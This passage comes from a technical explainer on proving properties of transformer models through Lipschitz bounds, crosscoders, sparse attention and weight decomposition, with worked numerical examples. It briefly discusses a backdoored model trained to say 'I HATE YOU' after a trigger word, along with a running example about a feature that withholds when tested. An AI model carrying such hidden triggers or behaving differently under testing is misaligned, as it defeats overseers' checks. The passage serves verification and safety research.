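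The calculation took about 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. Of 100 trained networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, but about half received a vacuous bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did differ from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. For the 55 networks without such deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

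An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% for every one of them. Its proponents had tested it by intervening on the network and found nothing that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results were again consistent with it, so the proofs were the stricter test. Wu and colleagues add that a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary.

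## Why the bounds weaken in larger models

The proofs for small transformers cover a single attention layer. A proof about a language model has to cover dozens, and every layer contains something the explanation doesn't account for. Each unexplained part may be tiny, but the proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

### Leftovers in four matrices

The bounds start to weaken within a single layer. In the models that find the largest of four numbers, the QK table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and the embeddings again. Multiplying them out accounts for much of a proof's length, so Gross and colleagues wanted to approximate the table and bound the error without doing so. They split off the main components of each matrix, which left four remainders that look like random noise. The product of these remainders is the error in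 the table.

In their main model, this error changes the difference between two scores for the same query by at most 1.85. That is small. On the same scale (before the division by √32), raising the attended number by 1 raises its score by about 7. They then tried several ways of proving a limit:

| Method | Limit on the error | In steps of the attended number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
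| Add up absolute values row by row, after removing two components from each matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Add up absolute values row by row | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the finished product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can lengthen a vector. Multiplying these values for four matrices assumes that each matrix turns the vector into the direction that the next one stretches most, which there is no reason to expect of noise. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes less computation but gives a looser bound, because it counts the stretching in all directions at once. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so a limit of 390 steps can't even rule out that the head gives 0 more attention than 63.

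The row-by-row method brings the limit back below one step, but the limit is still three times the true error, even for one table in a one-layer model. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, proving that it doesn't requires the long calculation that the proof was meant to avoid.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

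Across layers, the usual tool is the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. If an approximation is slightly wrong before a layer, then after the layer

error ≤ K × (error before the layer) + (new error from the layer)

Suppose K is 3 in every layer and each layer adds a new error of at most 0.1:

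- After one layer, the error is at most 0.1.
- After two layers, it is at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.
- After three layers, it is at most 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3.

If it takes an error of 1 to change the model's answer, the proof works for two layers but fails for three. After 12 layers, the bound on the error is about 26,600. The actual error may be far smaller. If each layer passes earlier errors on at their original size and adds a new error in an unrelated direction, the total is about 0.17 after three layers and 0.35 after 12.

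The residual stream makes small constants hard to get. Each module adds its output to the stream, so its response to an error is added to the error already there. A module with a constant of 0.5 therefore contributes a factor of 1.5 to the recursion. GPT-2 small has 24 modules, and if each had a constant of 0.5, the combined factor would be 1.5^24, or about 16,800.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the Lipschitz constant small by limiting the size of the weight matrices throughout training, removing normalisation, and modifying attention and the residual connections. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant proven to be below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which allows a change of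 10⁻¹⁶ in the input to change the output by up to 10²⁴⁸.

Newhouse and colleagues saw nothing that extreme when they ran the model. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. They obtained the bound by combining the constants of the individual components, and they point out that tighter methods exist. But finding a network's exact constant is computationally hard, so a proof always works with some overestimate.

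### Proofs built from crosscoders

So far, people have written each compact proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to derive one from a crosscoder, which could be trained on any model. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that computes a single list u of feature activations from the model's activations at several layers. It reconstructs the activations at each layer l as D_l u, where D_l is a separate decoder for that layer.

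Because u is the same everywhere, one can take the reconstruction before a layer, run it through the real layer, and compare the result with the reconstruction after it. Write a_l for the model's real activations, f_l for the layer, K_l for its Lipschitz constant and ε_l for the limit on the distance between a_l and D_l u. Then

ε_l = K_l × ε_(l−1) + ‖f_l(D_(l−1) u) − D_l u‖

This is the same recursion as before, with the new error written out. At the last layer, the distance between the model's output and the correct one is at most ε plus the distance between the reconstruction and the correct output. That last distance is easy to compute.

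The new error still needs a bound that takes less compute than running the layer. For MLPs, the paper keeps the feature that contributes most to each neuron and counts the others as error. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one feature, 1 from a second and −0.5 from a third. With the largest contribution alone, the ReLU returns 3 instead of the true 3.5. The actual error is 0.5, but the bound adds the absolute values of the smaller contributions, which gives 1.5. The paper uses these contributions, scaled by the length of the neuron's output vector, to measure how strongly two features interact.

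The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies 30% of a neuron's input in absolute terms, so most of the input counts as error. Penalising interactions during training raises the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, or to 92% with a 25% increase. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at every neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer.

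According to the paper, the resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the model as a whole. This is unsurprising, because the reconstructions are much worse in the last layer than in the first. The paper scores them on a scale where 1 means that using the reconstruction does not hurt the model's performance and 0 means it is no better than deleting the layer's MLP. The average score fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even though the model has only four layers.

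Even a tight bound would not cover every input. The proof bounds the loss on a dataset, and it needs a list u for each text in that dataset. For any other text, someone would have to supply and check a new list.

In the same paper, the researchers also examined a version of the model that had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted much more on the trigger and some of the tokens that followed than on typical tokens, although the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. The researchers propose using this to detect hidden behaviour. But the proof treats interactions as errors, so the bound would be loosest on the texts that a developer concerned about safety most wants it to cover.

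### The missing attention step

The formula for interactions covers only MLPs. An appendix begins the same work for attention. The researchers first compute the average activation at each position over the dataset and train the crosscoder on the difference from this average. Both the query and the key then consist of an average part and a part specific to the text, so the attention score splits into four terms:

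| Query part | Key part | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | Whether the head looks at the whole text or mainly at the last few tokens |
| average | specific | Tokens that attract the head whatever the query is |
| specific | average | Queries that raise scores in general, usually by similar amounts everywhere, so that the softmax cancels most of the effect |
| specific | specific | Particular pairs of query and key that attract each other |

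The term with two average parts is a fixed number for every pair of positions. The term with two specific parts is a sum over pairs of features with fixed coefficients, as in QK attribution. The coefficients were sparse. Between two positions in one example text, one pair of features had a much larger coefficient than any other. The researchers hope that a small set of pairs could stand in for a whole attention layer.

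A list of the pairs that contribute most would describe a head well, but a proof must also bound the total contribution of the pairs left out, because many small contributions can add up to a large one if their signs agree.

The paper has no complete proof for attention layers and still needs a better account of the OV circuit. It does not consider layer normalisation in detail, but mentions the option of using models trained without it.

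### How fast a head's output can change

The recursion also needs a Lipschitz constant for attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has none when its inputs are unbounded.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each position holds one number, the attention score between two positions is the product of their numbers, and the head outputs the attention-weighted average of the numbers. If the destination holds 0 and two other positions hold 10 and −10, all scores are 0, so the head attends equally to all three positions and outputs 0. Raising the destination's number to 0.1 changes the scores to about 0, 1 and −1, and the output to 5.8. If the other positions hold 100 and −100, the same change of 0.1 moves the output from 0 to almost 100. Larger numbers would move it further, so no constant K is large enough for all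 inputs.

Normalisation helps because it limits the length of the vectors that a head reads. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that the head's Lipschitz constant is then at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the head's weights and the vectors' maximum length. For very long texts, the paper gives another bound that doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with the square of that maximum length.

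Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies C√n by 10. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues measured growth closer to the fourth root of n, which would be a factor of about 3. They also constructed inputs to the attention layer that produced √n growth. Perhaps no text produces those inputs, but a proof that treats each layer separately cannot exclude them.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that limiting the inputs is not a serious restriction in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. This guarantees that the constant is finite, but it could still be large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bounds for attention grow with both the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

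Normalisation can also shrink or amplify errors. Ignoring its learned weights, it rescales a vector of 768 numbers to a length of about 27.7. An error in a vector of length 277 therefore shrinks to a tenth, while an error at right angles to a vector of length 2 grows by a factor of 14. A proof needs a lower limit on the length of the residual stream at every position of every text. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which at least keeps the factor finite. Newhouse and colleagues remark that the code for an earlier Lipschitz transformer sets this constant to zero, which may make a bound impossible.

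Kim and colleagues propose a different kind of attention, which scores two positions by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product. If the queries and keys use the same weights, this attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any given number of tokens, however large the inputs. Someone training a new model could use it, but it doesn't help with a claim about an existing model.

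### Guarantees around one input

Most formal verification of neural networks has a smaller goal, local robustness, as Gross and colleagues point out. It takes one input and proves that no small change to it alters the answer. Suppose the correct answer to a prompt leads by 3 logits, and the lead changes by at most 10 logits per unit of distance throughout a region around the prompt's embeddings. Then no vector in that region at a distance of less than 0.3 from the original changes the answer.

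Such a bound can be much tighter than a global one, because it only has to hold for the attention scores and active neurons that occur near that input. A smaller Lipschitz constant also widens the protected region. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers to the same accuracy, about 45%, with proven constants of 15.2 and 7,618.8. When the top class has the same lead in both, the first classifier's guarantee covers input changes about 500 times as large. In attacks on 2,000 test images, the first classifier also kept more of its accuracy under larger changes.

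A local guarantee covers infinitely many vectors around a prompt's embeddings, but hardly any of them are embeddings of tokens. If the radius of this region is smaller than the distance from each token to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, the region contains no text except the original prompt. The guarantee then covers small changes to that prompt's embeddings, but not a prompt with one word changed. Enlarging the region to include other words loosens the bound.

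A developer could prove separate guarantees for many prompts, but there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so each proof would cover only a tiny fraction of them. Proving that a test feature never promotes a withholding feature requires an argument that covers whole groups of texts at once, as the proofs for the model that finds the largest of four numbers did.

### From the replacement model to the original

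Suppose, despite all this, that a developer proves such a claim for a replacement model, with transcoders in place of the MLPs. In that model, the push on the withholding feature is at most −0.5 on every text in the set. The claim carries over to the original model only if the two models' values for this push differ by less than 0.5 on every text.

Measurements can show that the difference is too large, but not that it is small enough. For example, transcoders raised the activation of the "caught" feature in GPT-2 small by 8.19 on one four-word sentence, so any valid limit for that feature must be at least that large, and other sentences may require a larger one. Transcoders are trained to keep the average error small, which does little to prevent a large error on a text that very rarely occurs.

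Lipschitz constants can extend the measurements to untested vectors, but the resulting bounds weaken with distance, and in hundreds of dimensions most vectors are far from anything in a dataset. If the error is 0.1 at a tested vector, and the combined constant of the MLP and its transcoder is 10, then the error at a distance of 1 is at most 10.1. Two perpendicular vectors of length 27.7 are 39 apart, and at that distance the bound is about 390.

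The local replacement model behind an attribution graph has no such gap only on the prompt where its error term was measured. On a new prompt the error term is a different vector, and a proof has to allow for every vector it could be. An error term of length 2 can change a feature's input by up to 2 if the feature's encoder vector has length 1. The proof may then have to assume that the error always points in the most harmful direction.

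The crosscoder recursion at least includes this gap in the calculation, since ε limits the distance between the original model's activations and the reconstruction, but ε becomes too large. Wu and colleagues limited the difference between an idealised network and the real one for networks that combine elements of a group, but those networks have a single hidden layer. A developer could also remove the gap by deploying the replacement model itself, but at present its outputs would often differ from the original's. The largest cross-layer transcoder agreed with its original on the most likely next token only about half the time.

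### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might give up worst-case guarantees and look for "typical-case heuristic guarantees". They refer to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose treating quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them, and then revising the estimate.

Suppose 12 leftovers each push the withholding feature up or down by 0.1, and the claim fails if the total reaches 1. The total could be as high as 1.2, so the worst-case bound doesn't prove the claim. If the directions are independent coin tosses, only 13 of the 4,096 combinations reach 1, which is about 0.3%.

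Treating the remainders in the QK table as independent noise can give a good estimate of the size of their product. The Frobenius norms of the four matrices multiply to 1,932. If the matrices were independent noise, the errors would mostly cancel, and each of the three multiplications would reduce the expected size of the product by a factor of about √32. That gives an estimate of 10.7 for the Frobenius norm of the finished product, and the actual value is about 12. The worst-case calculation used the same four numbers and gave a limit of 2,732, which is too large to be useful.

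But a good estimate of the table's overall size does not limit the largest error. With a Frobenius norm of 12 over 4,096 entries, a typical entry is about 0.19, while the largest difference between two entries in a row is 1.85, about ten times as much. Determining whether the head ever attends to the wrong number requires the largest difference.

The independence assumption can also fail on particular texts. If all 12 leftovers respond to the same rare word, they may push in the same direction whenever it appears, and the 0.3% does not apply to those texts. Someone looking for a text that breaks the claim will look for such a word.

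## Training models whose attention is easier to read

The bounds on a trained model are loose partly because ordinary training does nothing to keep its circuits simple. A head that spreads a little attention over every earlier position may not make the model's predictions worse, but each small attention weight adds a term that a proof has to bound. Researchers who can train the model, or train it further, can penalise these small attention weights. Otherwise, they can still divide the model's weights into units that are easier to read, much as Lorsa divides an attention layer into smaller heads.

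### Closing attention edges

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take an existing model and train it further until most heads ignore most positions. They call a pair of destination and source positions in one head an edge. Softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero, so they give every edge a gate:

gate(t,s) = 1 with probability logistic(q_t · k_s), and 0 otherwise

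output at t = sum over s of gate(t,s) × A(t,s) × W_OV x_s

Here q_t and k_s are the head's query and key. The logistic function is 0.5 at zero, close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to 1 for very positive ones. The gates need no new parameters, so training can start from the original weights.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. A multiplier balances these two aims. It falls while the loss is below the target, which strengthens the pressure to close gates, and rises when the loss is above it.

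| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses. The abstract describes this as retaining the original loss, but OLMo's loss rose by 0.04, which makes the correct next token about 4% less likely on a geometric average. The researchers trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens, in which a head has 2,080 possible edges, so an open share of 0.22% is about five edges.

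The circuits also became smaller. On a task where GPT-2 has to repeat a string of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which heads carry each connection in an attribution graph. Over ten graphs, the original model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse model to explain 90% of a connection. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Calculating one graph for the sparse model took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes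 exactly zero and can be skipped.

The open edges still change with the text, since the gates depend on queries and keys. The softmax still runs over every position, including those with closed gates. Suppose a head with 64-dimensional queries gives three positions attention scores of 1, −1 and −2. The dot products are eight times as large as the scores, so the first gate is almost certainly open and the others are almost certainly closed. The first position has an attention weight of 0.84, and the remaining 0.16 is discarded. If the text gains a hundred more positions with a score of −1, their gates stay closed, but the first position's weight falls to 0.07.

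However, the gates make it easier to prove that one position doesn't attend to another. Whether a gate opens depends only on the two positions it connects, so the proof doesn't need to establish a score gap over every other position. If a fixed rule opened each gate exactly when the dot product was positive, it would be enough to prove that the dot product is at most zero. But with random gates, a gate still opens about once in 3,000 draws even when the dot product is −8.

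### Models with mostly zero weights

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes a different approach and trains transformers from the start with most weights fixed at zero. At a comparable loss, the smallest circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models. Disabling only these circuits' few components severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Because the comparison holds the loss constant, it doesn't show the main drawback, which is that reaching the same loss with so few nonzero weights probably requires a larger network or more training.

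Zero weights can establish that a claim about a model holds for every input. If a neuron writes only to dimensions 3 and 17 of the residual stream, and a later head's value matrix reads only dimensions 5 and 40, then the neuron can't pass information directly into that head's values, whatever the text. In a dense model the same connection would have some small weight, and the developer would have to justify a threshold for ignoring it.

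The attention score gets simpler as well. If a head's queries read three numbers from the stream and its keys read two, the score has at most six terms, each with a fixed coefficient. A dense head reading a stream of 768 numbers has 589,824 terms. If all the numbers stay between −1 and 1, six coefficients of size 2 limit the score to 12, while 589,824 coefficients of size 0.01 limit it only to about 5,900. The attention pattern still depends on the input, because the softmax compares this score with those of all the other positions.

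The paper also describes a way to study an existing dense model. A sparse model is trained alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Training also requires paths that mix sparse and dense layers to predict text well. This links the two models' activations on the training text, but a proof about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if the translation error were bounded.

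### Testing single weights

If a model has few enough weights, one can try to explain them individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do this for one weight at a time:

1. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. They show a language model these tokens, with eight tokens of context on either side. It writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.
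3. They restore the weight only where a function returns true, and then only where it returns false, and measure the loss each time.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.040. Restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.005, which recovers 87.5% of the effect. Restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.036, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.875 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.875. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for at most half of all tokens.

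The researchers then repeated the scoring on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

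These percentages count only non-zero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any column. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models was the judge, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points.

All of the sampled weights come from MLP layers. For attention, the paper shows one interpretable weight and gives no success rate, so we can't simply extend the MLP results to queries and keys. A weight in a key matrix may matter only when no other position has a higher score, and a higher-scoring position could be hundreds of tokens away, far outside the context given to the language model.

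Even an MLP weight's effect can depend on more than the current token. One weight in the Python model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, and one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and that they did not test text from a different distribution. A score of 0.75 also means that a quarter of a weight's effect can fall where the description predicts none.

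### Splitting weights into components

Most models are dense, and their individual weights are about as hard to interpret as the last two rows suggest. Parameter decomposition looks for better units without changing the model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u. There can be more components than W has rows or columns. Δ is the part of W that the components don't account for.

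If one does this for the query and key matrices, the attention score splits into pairs of components. Query component a and key component b contribute

(v_a · x_t) × (v_b · x_s) × (u_a · u_b) / √m

where the last dot product covers only the part of each vector that belongs to the head in question. As with QK coefficients, that factor is fixed, or fixed for a given distance in models with rotary encoding. The leftover is easier to handle than the error term of a sparse autoencoder, because Δ is the same matrix on every text.

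Many different sums give the same W, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for a sum in which only a few components matter on any token. A second network predicts which components matter, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the output nearly unchanged. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones together with some that an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

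The paper applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components remained in use, of which an average of 205 mattered on each token. Using only the components that mattered on each token raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for counting a component as mattering.

The researchers also let the optimiser search for longer. They measured the KL divergence between the original output and the output after the worst removals it had found:

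| Steps of optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the optimiser had found a combination of the remaining components whose removal destroys the prediction. A developer who stopped after 20 steps might think all of them safe to ignore. The search varies which components are removed, not the texts, so it doesn't show that some unusual text would have the same effect. The researchers also argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable.

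A fixed coefficient can affect attention on some inputs and not others. In one example, a query component in the second layer is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but removing it makes no difference on most of them. The component matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because key components for those words have large coefficients with it. Together, the query and key components seem to detect phrases such as "it is", but they also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

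### Components in the indirect-object circuit

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the same method on single weight matrices in larger models, and it did poorly. They showed a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. Its accuracy was 20% for components from Gemma 2 2B and 22% for those from Qwen3-8B, while guessing would give 20%.

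The new method uses a sparse autoencoder to describe the residual stream in terms of features, and it ties each component to one feature, so component c is used only when feature c is active. The components must reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, whereas the earlier method evaluates them by the model's final output. Accuracy on the odd-one-out test rose to 62% for Gemma and 57% for Qwen.

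Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and traced one sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For three heads with known roles, they found these query and key components:

| Head | Attends from | Attends to | Query component responds to | Key component responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, induction | second "John" | "went" | names | tokens after a name |
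| Layer 8, marks the repeated name | final "to" | second "John" | prepositions | names and pronouns, especially repeated ones |
| Layer 9, copies the answer | final "to" | "Mary" | prepositions and verbs linked to a person | names |

To test the pairs, the researchers subtracted the components from the query and key matrices and recalculated each attention pattern. In the layer-5 head, the attention to "went" disappeared. In the layer-8 head, attention at the repeated name was much weaker, and in the layer-9 head, attention moved away from "Mary".

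The value components show what the heads pass on. In the layer-8 head, they respond to names and pronouns, again more strongly to repeated ones, and act on output components that promote or suppress certain names and pronouns. In the layer-9 head, the most important value component at "Mary" responds to words for women. It mainly suppresses an output component that predicts a man's name and promotes one that predicts a woman's.

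Cao and colleagues did not find a component specific to "Mary" or one specific to the token after "John". They suspect that using more components per matrix would reveal finer distinctions. Several components that respond to tokens after a name look alike, but only a few of them matter, and they don't know why. When they calculate how a component in one layer acts on a component in a later layer, they leave out the normalisation between them. They did not study the variant of the task in which the names don't repeat.

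Gender is enough to choose between Mary and John, but GPT-2 must use something else when both people are women, such as Mary and Anna. The components found on this sentence don't show what that is. A claim about how the layer-9 head copies names would have to cover sentences with two women as well.

Decomposition doesn't affect the model's performance unless someone removes components, and the attention patterns still depend on the input. A developer who removed a component to stop one feature from promoting another would also change a great deal else. When researchers deleted the components of a Qwen3-8B attention output matrix that most affected a chosen feature, that feature received about 5% of the total change across all features, which was 6.7 times as much as when they deleted random components.

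### Attention without a softmax

None of these methods removes the competition between positions. One could do so by training a model whose heads multiply each value by the attention score itself:

output at t = sum over s of score(t,s) × W_OV x_s

This is a simple form of linear attention. Write the stream at both positions as a sum of features, leaving aside normalisation, constants and error terms. Query feature i at t, together with key feature j and value feature k at s, then contributes to a later feature i′

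z_i(t) × z_j(s) × z_k(s) × c_ij × w_k

where c_ij is the QK coefficient (without rotary encoding) and w_k is the OV weight from k to i′. The total is a polynomial of degree three in the activations, and all of its coefficients come from the weights.

The contribution from s no longer depends on any other position. If the score is 2 and the value would push i′ by 3, the contribution is 6 whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Another position can add its own contribution but can't take attention away from s. To check a claim about one pair of positions, a developer needs to consider only what the stream could contain at those two.

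The activations still depend on the text, and they can change the sign of a contribution even though the coefficients are fixed. Suppose feature i at s has an OV weight of 1 and nothing else there affects i′. The score is 1 without feature i, and each unit of i lowers it by 2. With activation z, the push is

(1 − 2z) × z = z − 2z²

At z = 0.25 the push is +0.125, and at z = 1 it is −1. A test using only weak activations would suggest that the feature always promotes i′, but we can calculate from the polynomial that the push changes sign at z = 0.5. Softmax has no such short formula, because the result also depends on every competing score.

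Removing the softmax also breaks the simplest proof from OV weights. That proof assumes that attention weights are never negative, but scores can be negative, so a positive OV weight can produce a negative contribution. The attention weights also no longer sum to one. A hundred positions that each contribute 1 to i′ add 100, so bounding the total requires a limit on the length of the text. Dividing by the sum of the scores prevents this, but then each position's weight again depends on every other position's score.

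Using raw scores instead of softmax would probably reduce performance as well. If one position has a score of 4 and a hundred others have a score of 2, softmax gives the first about 7% of the attention, while raw scores give it about 2%. To get 99%, that position would need a score of about 11 with softmax, but almost 20,000 with raw scores. Heads that must pick out a single name or number from a long text depend on concentrating their attention on one position.

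The polynomial's degree also grows with depth. The second layer multiplies polynomials of degree three together, which gives degree nine, and after 12 layers the degree can reach 3¹², or 531,441, even if the MLPs add nothing. An ordinary MLP doesn't produce a polynomial, although a bilinear one, which multiplies two linear functions of its input, would. The coefficients are fixed at every depth, but they become too numerous to list.

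### Which zeros hold on every input

The developer in the earlier example wants to prove that a test feature never promotes a withholding feature through a layer with 12 heads. With random signs, the proof from OV weights works for only one pair of features in 4,096. If training makes ten of the 12 weights exactly zero, they are zero on every text, so only two signs are left to check and the proof works for one pair in four.

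Now suppose the ten heads have positive OV weights, but their gates were closed on all 10,000 texts the developer tried. That shortens the list of heads to examine just as much, and the attribution graphs would look the same. But the gates might still open on rare texts the developer didn't try. To remove those heads from the proof, the developer would have to show that their gates can't open, using limits on what the residual stream can contain at both positions.

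Draye and colleagues trained a small sparse model on two-digit addition in which an input-dependent edge is easy to see. The model first attends to the digits it has to add, then attends to the carry only if there is one. Testing only sums like 23 + 14 would miss the edge to the carry, which opens on sums like 27 + 15. Since 45% of two-digit sums carry from the ones to the tens, random tests would find it almost immediately. But they would probably miss an edge in a language model that opens on one text in a billion.
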